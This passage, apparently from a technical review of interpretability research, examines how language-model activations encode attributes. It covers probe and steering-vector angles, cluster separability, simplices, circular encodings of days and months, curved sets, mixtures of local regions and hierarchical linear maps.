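The distinction also applies to single directions. Under a change of coordinates $h \mapsto Ah$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$, but a probe $w$ must become $(A^{-1})^\top w$ to keep giving the same outputs. In the tilted example, the step between languages runs along (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the probe that measures language without interference from the concepts is (0, 0, 1), so their cosine is 0.8. After the map that straightens the example, both point along (0, 0, 1), so their cosine is 1. Papers that compare probes with steering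 vectors by cosine therefore rely on a choice of inner product, usually without stating it.

Yao and colleagues add that researchers can't always choose which changes to allow, because the architecture determines some of them. Inside an attention head, multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every query–key product unchanged. (Methods that encode position by rotating queries and keys restrict this freedom but do not remove it.) Cosines between keys therefore do not describe the function the model computes. The same change has no effect on the residual stream, so it does not rule out claims about angles there.

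Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights and that the angles in that model are facts about it. But they argue that an angle that could change without changing what the model computes is a property of those particular weights, and that a researcher who wants to generalise from it should show that it recurs when the model is retrained from a different random start.

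## Clusters, regions and curved sets

Activations often fall into tight clusters, such as one for each language or topic. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can usually separate a few hundred such clusters without error, whatever labels we give them. Perfect separation is therefore weak evidence for a linear code in this case, even though, unlike a right angle, it does not depend on the choice of inner product.

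### Why clusters are easy to separate

Suppose the activations form $k$ clusters with centres $c_1, \dots, c_k$. Subtracting their mean makes the centres sum to zero, so they span at most $k-1$ dimensions, like the language vectors earlier. So finding that the centres for ten languages lie in a nine-dimensional subspace is not evidence that the model has a separate subspace for language.

Now take $d+1$ centres in $d$ dimensions that do not all lie in one hyperplane (a flat set of $d-1$ dimensions). Label each centre 1 or −1 in any way we like. A probe that reproduces the labels exactly has to satisfy

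$$w \cdot c_i + b = y_i \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $y_i$ is the label of centre $i$. These are $d+1$ linear equations in $d+1$ unknowns, namely the $d$ entries of $w$ and the constant $b$. They have a solution for every labelling unless some choice of $w$ and $b$, not all zero, makes $w \cdot c_i + b = 0$ for every centre. But then all the centres would lie in the hyperplane $w \cdot h + b = 0$, which we have ruled out. The same is true of fewer centres in general position, since we can add invented ones until there are $d+1$.

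Real clusters have some width. If every activation lies within a distance $\rho$ of its cluster's centre, the probe's output differs from its value at the centre by at most $\rho\lVert w\rVert$, so the probe separates the whole clusters as long as $\rho\lVert w\rVert < 1$.

A grid of 100 concepts in two languages has 200 clusters. In a 4,096-dimensional space, a flat boundary can normally split their centres in all $2^{200}$ ways. Separation remains easy well beyond $d+1$ points, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a flat boundary can produce exactly half of all possible splits of $2(d+1)$ points in general position, which is 8,194 points in 4,096 dimensions.

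An additive grid is more restrictive because its points are not in general position. Put "king" and "bridge" in French and Finnish at the corners of a square:

| | French | Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| bridge | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

No flat boundary can separate French "king" and Finnish "bridge" from the other two words, because both pairs have the same midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). If we add a third coordinate that is 1 for Finnish "bridge" and 0 for the rest, the probe $x + y - 2z - 0.5$ separates the two pairs. The third coordinate introduces an interaction between language and concept, which lets a probe learn a meaningless grouping. Researchers can use such groupings as a control. If a probe learns them as well as it learns the languages, its success with the languages is weak evidence of how the model encodes those languages.

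### Stronger tests of a linear code

One better test is to train the language probe on some concepts and test it on others. A probe that uses a language direction common to all concepts will still work on new ones, but a probe that has only learned the locations of 200 particular clusters will do no better than chance. Holding out sentences is not enough, because a new sentence about a bridge may fall in a cluster that was in the training data. For a concept probe, the equivalent test holds out languages.

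A stricter test asks whether changing the language produces the same vector for every concept. In the two-way decomposition, the shift from Finnish to French for concept $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = (v_{\text{Fr}} - v_{\text{Fi}}) + (r_{i,\text{Fr}} - r_{i,\text{Fi}}),$$

which is constant only if the interaction contributes equally for every concept. A simple score is the squared length of the average shift divided by the average squared length of the shifts. It is 1 if all the shifts are identical, and $1/p$ if the shifts of $p$ concepts are equally long and mutually perpendicular. In the earlier grid where French "king" moved to (5, 0, 1), the shifts are (3, 0, 2), (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 2). Their average is (1, 0, 2), so the score is 5/7, or about 0.71, although a linear probe still reads the language perfectly.

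Some attributes, such as time and temperature, have natural intermediate values. If a model encodes temperature along a line, an activation halfway between those for 20 and 40 degrees should behave like one for 30. Finding two clusters that a probe can separate doesn't test this, because the model may never use the space between them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes such a test for temperatures and colours. Moving activations along curved paths through the values changed the model's outputs smoothly and predictably. This supports a curved encoding, but evidence for a straight one would require the same result along a straight line. The test is harder to apply to an attribute such as language, because it is unclear what would count as halfway between French and Finnish.

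### Scientific topics in eleven models

In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam and colleagues tested whether abstracts from six scientific fields form separable clusters. They recorded last-token activations in every layer of 11 models with 124 million to 24 billion parameters. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they fitted a hard-margin support vector machine to look for a flat boundary that separated the two fields without errors. Most pairs became perfectly separable, especially in the later layers. The usual exception was computer science against electrical engineering and systems science.

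Because small samples are easy to separate, Saglam and colleagues excluded economics and quantitative finance, which had fewer than 4,000 abstracts each. By Cover's count, this precaution is only just enough. The widest model has 5,120 dimensions, so if two fields had 5,000 abstracts each, a flat boundary could produce more than half of all possible labellings. But the study used up to 20,000 abstracts per field. Two fields of that size give 40,000 points, and a random labelling of that many points would almost never be separable, so perfect separation at that size is a real finding about the activations.

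Masking the rarest words, then progressively more common ones, tested whether technical vocabulary was responsible for the separation between fields. Computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable after 10% masking, but the other pairs remained highly separable up to 50 or 60%, so their separation doesn't depend on a few specialist terms. It could still come from several correlated properties, such as topic, style and typical sentence structure, which the test does not distinguish.

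Larger models within a family separated the fields better. The researchers attribute this to wider spaces capturing more complex meanings, but wider spaces also make any set of points easier to separate. Projecting the larger model's activations onto a random subspace as wide as the smaller model's would show how much of the improvement is due to width alone.

These results have limited bearing on whether each attribute has one subspace. The centres of six fields span at most five dimensions in any model, and a flat boundary between two fields does not show that changing the field moves every text's activation in the same way. For another attribute, the researchers also tested an intervention. They compared activations for the same questions with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and added the difference between the two centres to other activations. The models then reliably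 gave step-by-step answers, which is evidence that the difference vector affects their behaviour.

### Categories as simplices

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed that the values of an attribute with several values form the corners of a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to more dimensions. They represent a category such as "mammal" by a vector computed from the whitened output vectors of its words. The vectors for "mammal", "bird", "reptile" and "fish" would then be the corners of a tetrahedron. They estimated vectors for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, in the Gemma model.

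The simplex is weak evidence for a special code because any $k$ points in general position are the corners of a simplex with $k-1$ dimensions. Golechha and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found simplices for categories of random words and for random output vectors. They add that even with a very large number of categories, one category's vector would rarely fall inside the shape formed by the others, since a random point in 2,048 dimensions almost always falls outside.

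A related but stronger claim about hierarchies is that the vector for a parent category, such as "animal", is perpendicular to the step from the parent to a subcategory, such as "mammal". One of the study's authors defended this claim in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the criticism. The author accepted that the original experiments lacked good baselines, and reported new ones. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the right angles remained, but only because the words in the subcategory also belonged to the parent.

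To see why, take three words with perpendicular vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and let each category's vector be the average of its words' vectors. The parent category contains all three words, so its vector is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). A subcategory with only the first word has the vector (1, 0, 0), and the step from the parent to it is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓). The dot product of the parent with this step is zero, whatever the words mean. If we instead estimate the parent from the other two words, its vector is (0, ½, ½), and its dot product with the step to (1, 0, 0) is −½, so the two are no longer perpendicular. But if the words also share a strong "animal" component, both estimates contain it and the angle stays close to 90 degrees.

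When the researchers estimated parent and subcategory from separate words in this way, the real vectors still gave right angles but the shuffled ones no longer did. This is good evidence that the right angles in hierarchies reflect something the model has learned. The author made a more modest case for the simplices, saying that the contribution was to give category vectors a length as well as a direction, from which such shapes naturally follow.

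A *regular* simplex, with all its corners equally far apart, would be a more specific finding. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) relates such shapes to neural collapse, the tendency of classification networks to gather each category's final-layer activations at its own corner of a simplex. Next-token prediction is also classification, so it may have a similar effect. But whitening and high dimension also make points nearly equidistant, so even this finding would need random categories as a control.

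### Days and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the seven days of the week as points around a circle, in order. Seven points could also form a simplex with six dimensions. The circle is more informative than a simplex because seven arbitrary points would almost never lie in a plane.

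If day $k$ is at the angle $\theta_k = 2\pi k/7$, its position is

$$\cos\theta_k\; b_1 + \sin\theta_k\; b_2,$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are perpendicular directions of length one. Every day is a weighted sum of the same two directions, so the circle lies in a linear subspace. Linear probes can also read the day. The dot product with Monday's position is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative for the others, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. But no single direction represents the whole week in order, because the reading along any direction rises for part of the circle and falls for the rest. The circle is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every feature is one direction, but not to the claim that each attribute has its own subspace. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in the second sense.

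A feature that spans two dimensions can sometimes be split into simpler features. Engels and colleagues call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts in either of two ways. The parts may be statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be for place names. Or the distribution may be a mixture of disjoint pieces, one of which has fewer dimensions, as with a code that gives every breed of dog its own axis. A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift does either of these. The coordinates of points on a circle are not independent in any rotation, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

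Real data never fit these definitions exactly, so the researchers measure how closely they fit. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that some projection places very close to a single value. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. The days in GPT-2 scored 0.95 and 0.48. By these indices, days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among the 1,000 clusters of sparse-autoencoder features they examined. The researchers could not interpret most of the other high-scoring clusters, so it is unclear how common such features are. They also found that the circles are better described as cones, because a third direction gives the strength of the feature.

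To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29, while GPT-2 answered only 8, although it also has the circle. In Mistral and Llama, they moved the starting day to another position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this had almost the same effect on the answer as replacing the whole activation. They also placed activations inside and outside the circle, at points that no real input produces, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

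These experiments show that later layers use the plane to get the starting day, but they don't show that the models add by rotating around the circle. In the earlier arithmetic study, Llama-3.1-8B seemed to add months as ordinary numbers at a later token. The two results are compatible if the model uses the first circle only to identify the starting month or day. Engels and colleagues found that the model copies this information to the last token in layers 15 to 17.

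The days of the week also pass a version of the test with intermediate values. The days alone form seven clusters with nothing between them. But in Mistral's layer 30, "very early on Monday" was closer to Sunday, and "very late on Monday" was closer to Tuesday. So the places between the clusters are meaningful, at least for these phrases.

### Why circles and other curves appear

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circles to a symmetry in text. How often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them, so January and March behave like June and August. A $12 \times 12$ table with this property has the same entries in every row, shifted by one place each time. The eigenvectors of such a table are waves around the year,

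$$\cos\!\big(2\pi n a/12\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \sin\!\big(2\pi n a/12\big),$$

where $a$ is the number of the month and $n$ is the number of complete waves. The sine and cosine waves with the same $n$ have equal eigenvalues. If word vectors follow this table, the pair with $n = 1$ places the months on a circle.

The pairs with larger $n$ add smaller loops in other planes, so twelve months can span up to eleven dimensions even when a plot of the two largest shows a neat circle. Karkada and colleagues also found that the arrangement persists when they remove every sentence in which two months occur together. They explain this by a hidden variable that affects many other words too (for months, presumably the time of year). Word statistics alone can therefore produce a circle, even if the model never calculates with it.

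Other attributes lie on curves or curved surfaces. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes how a model tracks the number of characters in a line of text to decide where to break it. The counts lie along a rippled curve. The ripples are a compromise between a straight line, which would need only one dimension but put neighbouring counts very close together, and a separate direction for every count, which would need far too many dimensions. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that models place stars and constellations on a sphere, which spans three dimensions.

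A curved set can look straight on a small scale. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), for example, a probe can read a model's estimate of an average locally, even though the activations bend considerably overall. A probe fitted to a narrow range of values may therefore fail outside that range, where the right direction is different. Two-dimensional plots are a poor way to choose between shapes, since almost any smooth set can look like an arc in them. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that directly compares rival shapes for the same feature.

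### A mixture of local regions

The covariance of a whole cloud reduces it to one ellipsoid. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead model activations as thousands of small Gaussian regions, each with its own centre and its own subspace. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers, assumes that an activation in region $k$ has the form

$$h = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon,$$

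where $\mu_k$ is the centre, the $R$ columns of $W_k$ span the local subspace, $z$ holds the coordinates within it and $\epsilon$ is noise. The covariance of the region is $W_kW_k^\top + \Psi$, where $\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances that all regions share. The method works as follows.

1. Record activations from one layer and use K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to choose the initial centres.
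2. Give all regions equal weight and start each $W_k$ with random numbers.
3. Adjust the centres, local subspaces, noise and weights together by gradient descent, so as to maximise the probability of the recorded activations.
4. For any activation, compute the probability that it belongs to each region, and estimate its coordinates within the likely ones.

They trained 12 such mixtures on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten dimensions in each local subspace. Each mixture used 100 million activations from ordinary text. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", whose local directions distinguished sports leagues from government bodies. Others covered broad topics, such as films, with local directions for genres. Concepts often spanned several regions. Of 670 regions from the 8,000-region mixtures, 61% had the same theme as at least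 one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% had the same theme as all three.

Shafran and colleagues tested the regions causally on two tasks. One swaps city attributes from *RAVEL*, and the other, MCQA, concerns the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. A supervised method learned a mask to select which centres and local directions to swap. The table gives percentage accuracy for the mixture and four alternatives, including the same masking method without the mixture.

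| | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | Masking alone | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma: language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma: country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma: answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama: continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama: language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
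| Llama: country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama: answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture does well on cities and slightly beats DAS on continents. It does much worse than DAS on the position of the answer, and in Llama even PCA beats it there. The comparison with sparse autoencoders is not quite fair, because the researchers trained the mixtures on the benchmark's own training data, whereas the autoencoders were general-purpose.

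Another experiment in Gemma swapped only the centres. Accuracy on continent, language and country hardly changed (86, 64 and 59), but accuracy on the position of the answer fell from 80 to 39. So the region an activation falls in seems to carry most of the usable information about a city, while the position of an answer depends on variation within a region.

To steer the model, the researchers moved activations part way towards a region's centre and scored the resulting text for fluency and relevance to the concept. In Gemma, the median score was about twice that of sparse autoencoders. In Llama, it was about a third higher, except in layer 8, where the results were weaker. Using more regions did not consistently improve results, and prompting the model worked better than any unsupervised method.

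These results show that regions are useful units for describing and changing activations, but they do not rule out global subspaces. A mixture with enough Gaussian regions can approximate almost any cloud of activations, including one in which every attribute has its own subspace.

### Hierarchies in different domains

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, give a more direct reason to doubt that one subspace always works everywhere. They studied hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each domain and each level of the hierarchy, they estimated a linear map from the activation for an item, such as "Osaka", to the activation for its parent, "Japan". They then ran the map backwards from the parent to get a direction for membership,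 such as "part of Japan".

They tested the maps on branches of the hierarchy that they had not used to fit them, which is a much harder test than separating known clusters. For places, for example, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right parent in 52% to 93% of cases, depending on the domain. Adding the new parent's direction and subtracting the old one's made the model prefer the new parent in 35% to 67% of cases. In Qwen3 14B, the same kind of intervention succeeded in as few as 12% of cases in two domains, even though the directions still identified most parents there.

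The maps performed best when the researchers limited them to about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of roughly 3,000 to 5,000. When they applied one domain's map to another domain, it often still identified the right parents, but interventions with it were much less successful and for some pairs of domains almost never worked. The subspaces from SVD of the maps also overlapped less between domains than within them, as measured by the average squared cosine of the principal angles. The maps may identify parents across domains partly because an item's activation is generally similar to its parent's, a similarity that many different maps would preserve.

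Sakata and colleagues also found that the hierarchies have a similar shape in all five domains. They compared the topology of the clouds of directions, meaning features such as connected groups and holes, without matching individual points. Distances between domains were usually 0.3 to 2.5, compared with about 4.3 between a domain and nouns from ordinary texts. The comparison is suggestive, but part of the difference could come from processing, because the domains' directions had been through a linear map and averaging, while the nouns' activations came directly from the model.

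The findings count against a single subspace for category membership in general, but not against one subspace per attribute, because the country of a city and the class of an animal are different attributes. The corresponding test for language is whether the shift from Finnish to French is the same for food as for law. Earlier results from Punglia and colleagues suggest that the shift between languages depends somewhat on the domain, since language directions from competition maths problems missed part of the difference between languages in school problems.

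### Local and global descriptions together

A local description can be compatible with a global one. At each point on the circle of days, a small change in time moves the activation along a line. The direction of this line changes through the week, but all seven lines lie in one plane. That plane is the correct global subspace, though it also contains points that correspond to no day, such as the circle's centre. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding concepts in activations, therefore considers curved sets as well as flat ones.

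Separate subspaces for language and concept would produce local regions too. If the activations are additive and each region contains one concept in many languages, then

$$h_{ij} = (m + u_i) + v_j .$$

The centre of the region is $m + u_i$, and the variation within it comes entirely from the language vectors. The regions have different centres but the same local subspace. A mixture of factor analyzers would describe these activations well, and so would one concept subspace and one language subspace.

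With an interaction, the variation within a region is $v_j + r_{ij}$, so the local subspaces can have different orientations for different concepts. Some global subspace always contains all of them, but it may be too large to be useful. For example, 1,000 regions with ten local dimensions each have 10,000 directions in total, which could span all 4,096 of Llama's dimensions.

Researchers can also sometimes choose between descriptions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes the character counts as both a set of discrete features and a continuous curve, and notes that the two can sometimes be equivalent. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies the image model DINOv2, proposes as a working hypothesis about vision models that activations are sums of points from several convex regions, with concepts as landmarks rather than unlimited directions.

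Researchers can measure whether local language subspaces agree by using parallel texts to estimate the language directions separately for each group of related concepts, then computing the principal angles between the groups' subspaces. Repeating the comparison between two halves of each group's data would show how much disagreement to expect from noise. If the angles between groups were no larger than the angles between halves of the same group, one language subspace would be enough for all the concepts tested.
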